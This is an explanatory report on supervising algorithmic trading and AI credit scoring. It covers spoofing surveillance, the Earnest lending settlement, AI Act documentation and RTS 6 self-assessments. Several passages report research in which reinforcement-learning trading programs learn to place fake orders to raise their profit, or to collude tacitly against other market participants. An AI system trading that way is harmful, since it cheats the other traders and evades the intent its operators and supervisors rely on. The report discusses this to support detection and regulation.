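A firm's automated surveillance checks its own and its clients' orders for patterns such as spoofing, which is faking demand or supply with orders meant to be cancelled. Layering is a form of spoofing that spreads the false orders over several prices. For example, a program has 2,000 shares to sell when the best bid is €20.00. It places buy orders totalling 30,000 shares at €19.99, €19.98 and €19.97. Other traders see the demand and bid €20.03. The program sells its 2,000 shares at that price and cancels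 the buy orders within a second. It gains €60 over selling at €20.00, and it can repeat this hundreds of times a day.

A surveillance system can look for that sequence: large orders on one side, a small trade on the other, then rapid cancellation of the large orders. Honest market makers also cancel quotes after a trade, because their position has changed, so an analyst would check whether the large orders appear only when the program wants to trade the other way, and how often they result in a trade. If the alert is too sensitive, it produces more cases than analysts can review. At ten minutes each, 200 alerts a day would take about 33 hours of work.

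To detect insider dealing after a takeover bid lifts a share by 25%, the system can list everyone who bought in the previous fortnight and rank them by how unusual the purchase was for them. Analysts then ask who could have known about the bid. A trading algorithm can also lead to insider dealing if someone feeds it the wrong data. For example, a bank's lending department may know that a listed company is about to miss a loan payment, and a trading signal built on those credit files would be using inside information. The check before release is a list of every data source, naming the person who confirmed that the trading desk may use it.

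UK firms and trading venues sent the FCA 3,806 suspicious transaction and order reports in 2025, and 82% concerned insider dealing, according to the FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026). This does not show that manipulation is rare, because a purchase just before a takeover is much easier to find than a pattern among millions of cancelled orders. The same report found incomplete data feeds, badly calibrated alerts and weak testing of surveillance models at some firms. Before the fines for the basket order, the FCA had fined Citigroup's London firm £12.6 million for failings in how it detected market abuse.

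Surveillance alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day, so a program can spoof for a whole session before anyone looks. Firms therefore have good reason to test conduct before release, as the FCA's 2025 review urged them to consider. A program that learns by maximising profit may learn to place fake orders without being told to, if they raise its profit in a simulator. The firm can run its surveillance system on the program's simulated orders, and add known spoofing patterns to check that the alerts work. Testing on replayed data would give false reassurance, because the prices don't respond to the program's orders and so spoofing never raises its profit.

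### Trading programs that learn to collude

Several learning programs can also harm a market together even when each one's orders look harmless. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* in which the informed traders were programs that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The programs made higher profits than they would have under competition, as a cartel would, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

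The market was a version of a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In it, informed traders know what a share is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and the price moves with everyone's combined orders. A simple example shows why traders profit from holding back. Two traders know that a share is worth €1.20 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by €0.10.

| Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
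|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 (competition) | €0.80 | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 (both hold back) | €0.60 | €1,800 | €1,800 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 (A breaks ranks) | €0.75 | €2,025 | €1,350 |

When both traders hold back, the price reflects only half of what they know, compared with two thirds when they compete. The people who sell to them lose the difference. But each trader can earn even more by trading more while the other holds back, so their restraint lasts only if something prevents this.

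Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms, one of which is a price trigger. Neither program has access to the other's orders, but both receive the price. If it rises by more than restrained trading would explain, they trade aggressively for a while. If A trades more than the restrained amount, it gains €225 once but loses €200 in each round of full competition that follows, so two such rounds are enough to make the extra trading unprofitable. The trigger works only if random trading is light, because A's extra purchases move the price by just 15 cents. It also requires many investors whose trades don't depend on information about the share's value.

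The other mechanism is a flaw in learning that the researchers call over-pruning, and it needs no threat of punishment. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate Q of how profitable each action is:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (latest profit + γ × best Q in the next round)

Here α is the weight on the latest result and γ the weight on future profits. Suppose α = 0.2 and γ = 0, and the other trader buys 3,000 shares. The program correctly estimates the profit from buying 4,500 shares at €2,025 and from buying 3,000 at €1,800. Then random buying pushes the price up by another €0.90. With 4,500 shares the program would lose €2,025, and its estimate would fall to €1,215. With 3,000 shares it would lose €900, and its estimate would fall to €1,260. After one such loss with each action, the program would wrongly rate the more cautious purchase of 3,000 shares higher.

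The program now stops buying 4,500, so it gets no further results that could show the loss was bad luck. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because a program keeps using an action it overrates and the later results correct the estimate. Programs that learn in the same way tend to become similarly cautious, and they all profit from it. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), collusion through punishment arises only when prices are not too efficient, while the learning bias persists even in efficient markets. According to the same review, programs trained on similar data may also share errors, so their mistakes would not cancel out.

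The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that its market makers set prices by a fixed rule, whereas in modern markets the line between market makers and informed traders is blurred. The results also describe programs in an endlessly repeated game after their learning has settled, as Yang (2025) makes clear in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a discussion of the paper. Real markets may change before learning settles, and a newcomer with a different method could take the profits that the others leave. The experiment shows that collusive results can arise without a plan, but it does not show how often they would arise on a real exchange.

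AI systems that trade autonomously are unlikely to be widespread in Britain yet. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that a Bank of England and FCA survey found only limited use of AI for this purpose. But research is moving towards more practical programs. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), for example, studies collusive behaviour among learning algorithms that execute large orders.

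Existing law would be hard to apply to such a case. Competition law in the EU and the US generally requires an agreement or some form of coordination, and firms may adapt independently to their rivals. Market abuse law in the EU and UK can apply without intent, but it targets false signals and artificial prices, and a trader who merely buys less sends no false signal. The US ban on spoofing in futures markets requires an intent to cancel, which is hard to attribute to a program that learned to do so by itself.

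Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. He has a point about the word, since the researchers' own description rules out the agreement or intent that most cartel laws require. But the sellers in the example are just as badly off whatever one calls it. A rule based on outcomes would avoid the problem of intent, but applying it would require knowing what profits competition would have produced. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation, but nobody can in a real market.

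The RTS 6 controls would not help either, because they stop orders that are too large or too frequent, and these orders are smaller than usual. A firm could still run its program in a simulator against copies of itself to see whether it trades less, or turns aggressive after an unexpected price move. The firm has little commercial reason to run this test, because trading less made more money. Supervisors are better placed to detect the behaviour because they can obtain orders from all the firms in a market.

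### The rules in the US and the UK

The US has no single list of tests like the one in RTS 6. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits, fall outside sensible sizes or prices, or look like duplicates. It does not require a capacity test at twice the peak or set a five-second deadline for alerts. FINRA has published guidance on testing algorithms, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission leaves futures exchanges to set rules against disruptive trading. The New York desk's basket limit suggests that a firm's own choices can matter as much as the rules.

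The UK has not replaced its version of RTS 6 with rules in the FCA's Handbook, so UK firms must still meet it as well as MAR 7A, the Handbook's chapter on algorithmic trading, which Citigroup breached. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) summarises the FCA's July 2026 proposals to move parts of two related standards, RTS 1 and RTS 7, into the Handbook and revoke a third, RTS 8. The summary does not mention RTS 6. The FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

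## Assembling the evidence a supervisor will read

Supervisors usually assess a firm's model tests after the fact, by reading its records, asking for the data and questioning the people who signed off. The file therefore has to show an outsider, perhaps two years later, what the firm checked, found and changed.

For trading, RTS 6 requires a yearly report and specifies who must approve it. US lending law has no equivalent list of required documents, so lenders have built their files around what examiners ask for. One of the clearest public lists of what a credit file should contain comes from a case brought by a state, which alleged that much of the file was missing.

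### Earnest's policies and missing records

The student lender Earnest denied Massachusetts's allegations but paid the state $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle and avoid a lawsuit. The settlement agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the allegations.

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose inputs and weights staff chose because they expected them to predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often borrowers from each college default. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in approvals and in loan terms. Two people with identical incomes and repayment records could get different scores if they had attended different colleges.

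The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and never checked whether its underwriters treated similar applicants alike. Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. Any bias in those decisions could have passed into the new model even if nobody chose a biased input.

One Earnest policy required its compliance officer to receive a written certificate that each new lending criterion met the fair lending policy. According to the state, the officer never received one. Another policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters overrode the model at their own discretion, and the company had no practice for recording why. A reviewer who read only the policies would have credited Earnest with two sensible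 controls. Asking to see the latest certificate would have shown that the company wasn't following the first.

The settlement requires Earnest to list every lending model at least once a year, with its training algorithm, training and test data, current settings, dates of use and fair lending results. Earnest must keep a similar list of its knockout rules, which refuse applicants automatically, and name a person responsible for them. US bank regulators ask for less, since a simple refusal rule probably isn't a model under their 2026 guidance. Yet the dispute was partly over such a rule, which Earnest used until June 2023 to refuse anyone without at least a green card before assessing whether they could repay.

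Earnest must test its models and rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Staff must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions. For each application, the company must keep the inputs, the prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision, the price and any later default. With those records and an estimate of each applicant's race, an outsider could recalculate the racial gaps in approvals and prices without relying on Earnest's summary.

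The company has to keep records of its lending decisions for four years. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender that copies these terms should keep its records longer.

Earnest has 180 days to review its own compliance, 90 more to correct what it finds and 60 more to report, so the state may not receive the first report until 330 days after the settlement took effect. Annual reports follow for three years, and the state can ask for the raw data.

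The settlement sets no limit on the gap between groups and does not explicitly require a search for less discriminatory models. Earnest could deliver every document on time and still leave a wide gap in place, unless somebody showed that the gap was illegal. That has been harder to show under ECOA since July 2026. But Massachusetts also has its own consumer-protection law, and the state made clear in April 2024 that this law covers AI (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

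### Five documents for a credit model

A US credit file needs at least five documents. There is no federal rule on who must sign them, so the signers in the middle column below are based on who does the work.

| Document | Who should sign | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The model's owner in the lending business | Describes a model that the lender has since replaced |
| Validation report | The lead validator | Repeats the developers' description and finds nothing wrong |
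| Disparity results | The head of fair lending | Gives one ratio and the word "pass" |
| Search log | Whoever ran the search, and the head of fair lending | Lists only the winning model |
| Business justification memo | The executive who chose the model | States that no viable alternative exists, without figures |

A reviewer can check a model's inventory entry against a single refused application. The decision record should show which version of the model produced the score, and the inventory should describe that version. If the versions differ, the validation report may also cover the wrong one.

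A useful validation report lists each problem with the name of the person who must fix it and a deadline. It may also limit how the lender uses the model, for example by excluding applicants with less than a year of credit history. The reviewer should check whether the software enforces that limit.

The disparity results need enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation, including the counts behind every rate and the method used to assign applicants to groups. Some of this may be missing because lawyers commissioned the analysis and claim privilege over it. US law lets a bank show a privileged document to its federal examiners without losing the privilege against private plaintiffs, so privilege is a weak reason to give examiners nothing. An outside reviewer not covered by this rule can still ask for a list of what the lender has withheld.

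The search log should have a row for every candidate model. For the lender in the earlier example, whose baseline had an AUC of 0.750 and an AIR of 0.75, part of it might look like this:

| Trained on | Change from the baseline | AUC | AIR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | None | 0.750 | 0.75 | Starting point |
| 9 March | Removed length of credit history | 0.731 | 0.78 | Rejected: loses more accuracy than the 16 March model and narrows the gap less |
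| 11 March | Added rent payments | 0.747 | 0.82 | Adopted: costs 1.6% of expected profit |
| 16 March | Added rent payments and removed length of credit history | 0.735 | 0.86 | Rejected: costs 7.9% of expected profit |

One lawyer told Black and colleagues that regulators expected lenders to document these searches, and that the lawyer's institution did so to "show we've done our homework".

Lenders have a reason to trim the log, because a complete one shows anyone challenging them which fairer models they trained and rejected. But a lender that keeps only the record of the model it chose cannot prove that it searched for others, and deleted rows look worse in court than rejected models. A lender is in a much better position if it recorded a good reason for each rejection at the time. Software that writes each row automatically also removes the temptation to edit.

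### The business justification memo

When a model that a lender wants to launch has a disparate impact, staff often write a memo, report or slide deck for the regulator explaining why the lender should use the model anyway. A vendor told Black and colleagues that the document describes the model, lists its inputs, and gives its performance and test results. It also states whether the search found any viable alternatives and why the lender did or did not adopt them.

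For the lender above, a good memo would give the cost of each additional protected applicant approved, which was about $390 for the adopted model and about $2,800 for going further. An examiner may disagree with the executive's choice but can follow the reasoning and check the numbers.

The interviews suggest that many memos fall well short of this. Some institutions were comfortable justifying a disparity by projected losses or standard industry practice, without looking for another model. An engineer gave the example of a lender arguing that Black applicants have lower credit scores because their observed default risk is higher. That may help explain the disparity, but it doesn't address whether another model would serve the lender's purpose with a smaller disparity.

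Black and colleagues call this defensive documentation, in which staff justify an existing practice to a regulator instead of earnestly looking for a fairer one. One engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance of doing the LDA search", which the engineer saw as very different from wanting to find a better model.

A defensive memo can be useful. Disparate-impact law permits a gap between groups that the lender can justify, so writing down the justification is part of complying. The memo also commits the lender to a reason that a court or examiner can test later. Memos become a problem when staff write the conclusion before they have the evidence, or repeat the same paragraph about industry practice in every memo. A reviewer can spot the repetition by reading ten memos in a row.

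Since the CFPB's 2026 rule, lenders that make only car loans may stop writing these memos unless state law gives them a reason to continue.

### What the AI Act adds for credit scoring

In the EU, much of the file will be compulsory from 2 December 2027. Firms that start now should work from the amended AI Act, such as the marked-up version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because checklists from 2024 are out of date.

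The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own score is both. If a bank buys a score, the vendor is the provider and the bank has fewer duties.

| Document | Who is responsible | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Reports overall accuracy and nothing about particular groups |
| Logs | The provider builds them in; the lender keeps them | Record the score without the inputs or the model version |
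| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Lender | Claims there is no risk of ethnic bias because ethnic origin is not an input |
| Declaration of conformity and registration | Provider | Describes the purpose so vaguely that it could fit any model |

The technical documentation covers the design choices and their rationale, the data, the tests and later changes. It must include the trade-offs the developers made, the metrics they used to assess potentially discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that compared several models has to explain here why it chose one. European files may therefore contain something close to the American search log, although the Act does not require a search for the least discriminatory model.

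Logs record what the system did while it was in use. Lenders must keep them for at least six months, unless other rules require longer. Six months is too short for credit, because a borrower may complain long after the decision. The best test of a log is to recreate the score of an applicant refused last year, using the recorded inputs and the archived model. If the result differs by even a few points, the lender cannot be sure that the reasons it gave the applicant were right.

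The lender writes the impact assessment itself. The Act requires one for high-risk uses by public bodies and some private firms, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* confirms that this includes anyone using AI to evaluate creditworthiness or set a credit score. The lender describes how and how often it will use the system, who the system could harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what the lender will do if harm occurs, including how customers can complain.

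The lender must finish the assessment before first using the system and update it when any of the facts in it change. It then sends the results to the national authority on a standard template, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work, but the lender may copy an assessment that doesn't fit its own borrowers. For example, a provider may have assessed its score for prime borrowers buying cars, while a lender offering emergency loans to people with recent defaults would face different risks even with identical software.

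Before release, the provider signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements and registers it in an EU database that the public can search. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without needing outside approval. Until a supervisor examines the system, the reliability of the declaration therefore depends on the honesty and competence of the provider's staff.

### Reusing a bank's existing documents

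Banks already have many of these records, and the AI Act lets them avoid some duplication. A bank that follows the EU's internal governance rules for financial firms satisfies most of the duty to run a quality management system. It still needs the Act's own procedures for managing risk, monitoring the system after release and reporting serious incidents. It can keep the technical documentation and logs with its other regulatory records. Following the governance rules also satisfies the lender's duty to monitor how the system operates.

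The European Banking Authority compared the two sets of rules in November 2025, concentrating on credit scoring. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the Authority found a lender's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complement existing banking and payments law. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the Authority saw no significant contradictions, but noted that the Act offers no shortcuts for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even though financial law already has extensive requirements in these areas.

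Of the requirements without a shortcut, data governance matters most for fairness. A bank's validation report for its capital calculations may show convincingly that the model predicts losses across the whole portfolio, but it usually contains little evidence on whether the data under-represents recent immigrants or the model overestimates women's risk. Reusing that report in the AI Act file leaves those questions unanswered. A table listing each requirement of the Act and the existing document and page, if any, that cover it would show where new work is needed.

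### The state of the technical standards

Providers can also use harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The first is EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. It applies to every sector and is part of a wider set, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the subjects of standards still in development. Orrick notes that problems with the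 standards contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties.

The finished standard, EN 18286, is of limited help to banks because it covers quality management, where existing governance rules already satisfy most of the Act's requirements. The standards on data and human oversight, where banks get no such relief, are still unfinished. EN 18286 will be more useful to companies that sell credit scores and do not fall under financial governance rules. Some small vendors will also be able to use a simplified technical documentation form, which the July amendments extended to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

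Following the EU's AI standards will count as evidence of compliance, so it matters who writes them. In November the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The yearly self-assessment of a trading firm

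Trading firms can more easily tell what to write because Article 9 of RTS 6 requires them to review their trading systems, algorithms and strategies every year, along with their governance, business continuity plans and overall compliance, and to produce a validation report.

Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm's self-assessment should go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether the firm complies with each relevant one, and clearly explain why. The risk management function leads the self-assessment, internal audit reviews it if the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

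| Articles of RTS 6 | Useful evidence | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: governance | Names of the people who approve algorithms, and a case in which they delayed one | An organisation chart |
| 2–3: compliance and other staff | Training records and the questions compliance staff raised | "Staff have suitable experience" |
| 4: bought or outsourced systems | The contract, the vendor's test results and the firm's own tests | A letter of assurance from the vendor |
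| 5–8: testing and release | Dated results for each strategy, including failed tests | The testing policy |
| 10: capacity | The busiest moment of the past six months, the rate tested and the date | "Systems have ample capacity" |
| 11: changes | Every material change, with its time and approver | A list of major releases |
| 12 and 14: emergency stop and continuity | The time staff took in the last drill | The plan, without a drill |
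| 13: market abuse surveillance | A sample of alerts with the analysts' reasoning | The number of alerts closed |
| 15–17: order limits and monitoring | Each limit, the data behind it and how often it triggered | "Controls are in place" |
| 18: security | The access list, checked against staff who have left | The password policy |

The remaining articles apply mainly to firms that give clients direct access to a market, clear other firms' trades or trade at high frequency. An annex to RTS 6 lists criteria for judging how large and complex a firm's trading is. ESMA says firms should take these criteria into account but do not have to "comply" with them, so a self-assessment that treats them as requirements suggests its writer misunderstood the rule.

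ESMA also expects firms to count how often each order limit triggers and to use the figures when they review the limits. A count of zero can mean that a limit is sensible or that it is far too high. If a firm's largest genuine order last year was €18,000, a limit of €50,000 that never triggered may be sensible, but a limit of €5 million that never triggered would let through an order nearly 280 times the size of that largest genuine order.

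Risk managers help to set the order limits and monitor live trading, so they partly judge their own work when they write the self-assessment. Internal audit is the main safeguard, but small firms may not have an audit function.

The self-assessment also relies on a complete inventory of algorithms. A good entry describes what the algorithm is meant to do, who owns it, who may operate it, where it trades and which limits apply. The description of intended behaviour is most worth reading, because without it nobody can tell whether a surprising order was a fault.

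### What the FCA found in ten firms

The FCA's 2025 review of ten firms that trade with their own money is the best public evidence on these self-assessments. The FCA looked at whether each firm had addressed every part of RTS 6, how good its self-assessment was and whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

The documents were better than in a similar review in 2018, and larger firms generally produced the most comprehensive ones. But the FCA found that some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6 altogether, such as those on outsourced IT and training for compliance staff. Others relied on out-of-date policies or were slow to fix problems they had already identified. Some inventories did not list who could operate each algorithm.

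Some firms had external auditors check the self-assessment, which often led to recommendations that the firm tracked to completion. This is about as close as the review comes to showing that a document changed something. Many firms required several business areas to approve a new algorithm. At some of these firms, compliance staff seriously challenged the developers about how it would behave, but at other firms they did not know enough about algorithmic trading to do so.

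Another good practice is to guard against misclassified changes, since any change log relies on somebody's judgement of what is material. Some firms looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Others removed the need for that judgement by having a senior manager approve every change, though this could easily become a formality at a firm that makes 50 changes a day.

The review also found firms that tested their algorithms without formal written policies or procedures, so the size of a firm's file doesn't reliably show whether it does the testing. A supervisor can ask a firm with few records to repeat a test on the spot, but cannot give it much credit for tests it didn't document.

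The FCA reported its findings with words like "some", "many" and "most". In a group of ten, "some" could mean two firms or five. The FCA gave one exact figure only in reply to a freedom of information request, confirming in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required attestations from two firms. An attestation is a firm's formal statement, normally signed by a senior manager, that it has met or will meet a requirement. It makes one person answerable, but the supervisor still has to check later whether the firm made the promised change.

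The FCA attached a copy of the data request it had sent to the ten firms. Other trading firms can rehearse by answering the same request from their own records and timing how long it takes. A firm that needs three weeks to produce something it claims to monitor daily has found a problem to fix. The FCA also said it had made no further data requests since the review, though this reply came only about a month after it published the findings.

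### Telling real checking from defensive paperwork

Dates are the quickest thing to check. In the search log above, the lender trained its first alternative on 9 March. If the justification memo is dated 4 March and states that no viable alternative exists, somebody wrote that conclusion before the lender had trained any alternatives. A trading firm has the same problem if its test report is dated after the algorithm's first live order. Where possible, the reviewer should take dates from the systems that ran the tests, since anyone can type a date into a report.

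Records of overrides show whether staff follow the rules when doing so is inconvenient. Overrides include loan officers' exceptions to a model's recommendation, executives' refusals to adopt a fairer model and risk staff's release of blocked orders. The reviewer should choose which cases to examine, because the firm would choose favorable ones. If one override in ten lacks a written reason, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.9³⁰). The reviewer should also question a log with no overrides, because exceptions may have gone unrecorded, as those made by Earnest's underwriters did.

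The most informative evidence is a decision that changed because somebody objected. A reviewer can often find one by comparing the first draft of a memo or limit with the final version. Suppose a validation team raised 40 findings last year, and developers resolved 38 by rewriting documentation and two by changing a model. The two model changes are more informative than the 38 documentation fixes. If no finding led to a model change in several years, either the models were unusually good or the validators had little influence, and the reviewer could ask the validators in private which it was.

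A determined firm can fake any of these signs. Once staff know that reviewers look for changes after a challenge, they can leave a small flaw in the first draft for the validators to catch. The effects of a real check are harder to fake. The reviewer can test whether the gap in approvals narrowed after the lender adopted the new model, or whether an order limit blocks an absurd order in the test system. Customer complaints and incident reports also help, because they usually come from people who didn't write the file.

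### Why outsiders know so little about what works

Much of the best evidence is confidential. US regulators treat their examination findings as secret, and a bank generally may not publish the findings about itself. Black and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Secrecy lets lenders speak candidly to examiners and may encourage them to try new methods, since they can admit to finding a gap without the admission becoming public. But it also keeps researchers and legislators from knowing how supervision works in practice, and it can keep methods in use that suit the industry and do little to reduce discrimination.

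Secrecy also makes a change of policy harder to notice. Before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its regulation, it wrote in a memo that it would not supervise or enforce on the basis of statistical evidence alone. The memo largely ended its review of disparate impact, but applicants refused credit before the regulation changed had no way of knowing that.

The available public evidence is lopsided. Settlements such as Earnest's describe only alleged failures, and the Upstart monitorship, the interviews with fair lending staff and the FCA's review each cover a limited set of firms.

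None of these sources links the quality of a firm's documents to later outcomes for its customers or markets. Nobody outside the supervisors can say whether lenders with detailed search logs have smaller gaps in approvals, or whether trading firms with better self-assessments have fewer accidents. Supervisors could probably find out, and they could publish aggregate figures without naming anyone, such as how many examined lenders kept a search log, how many adopted an alternative, and how much the typical gap narrowed when they did.
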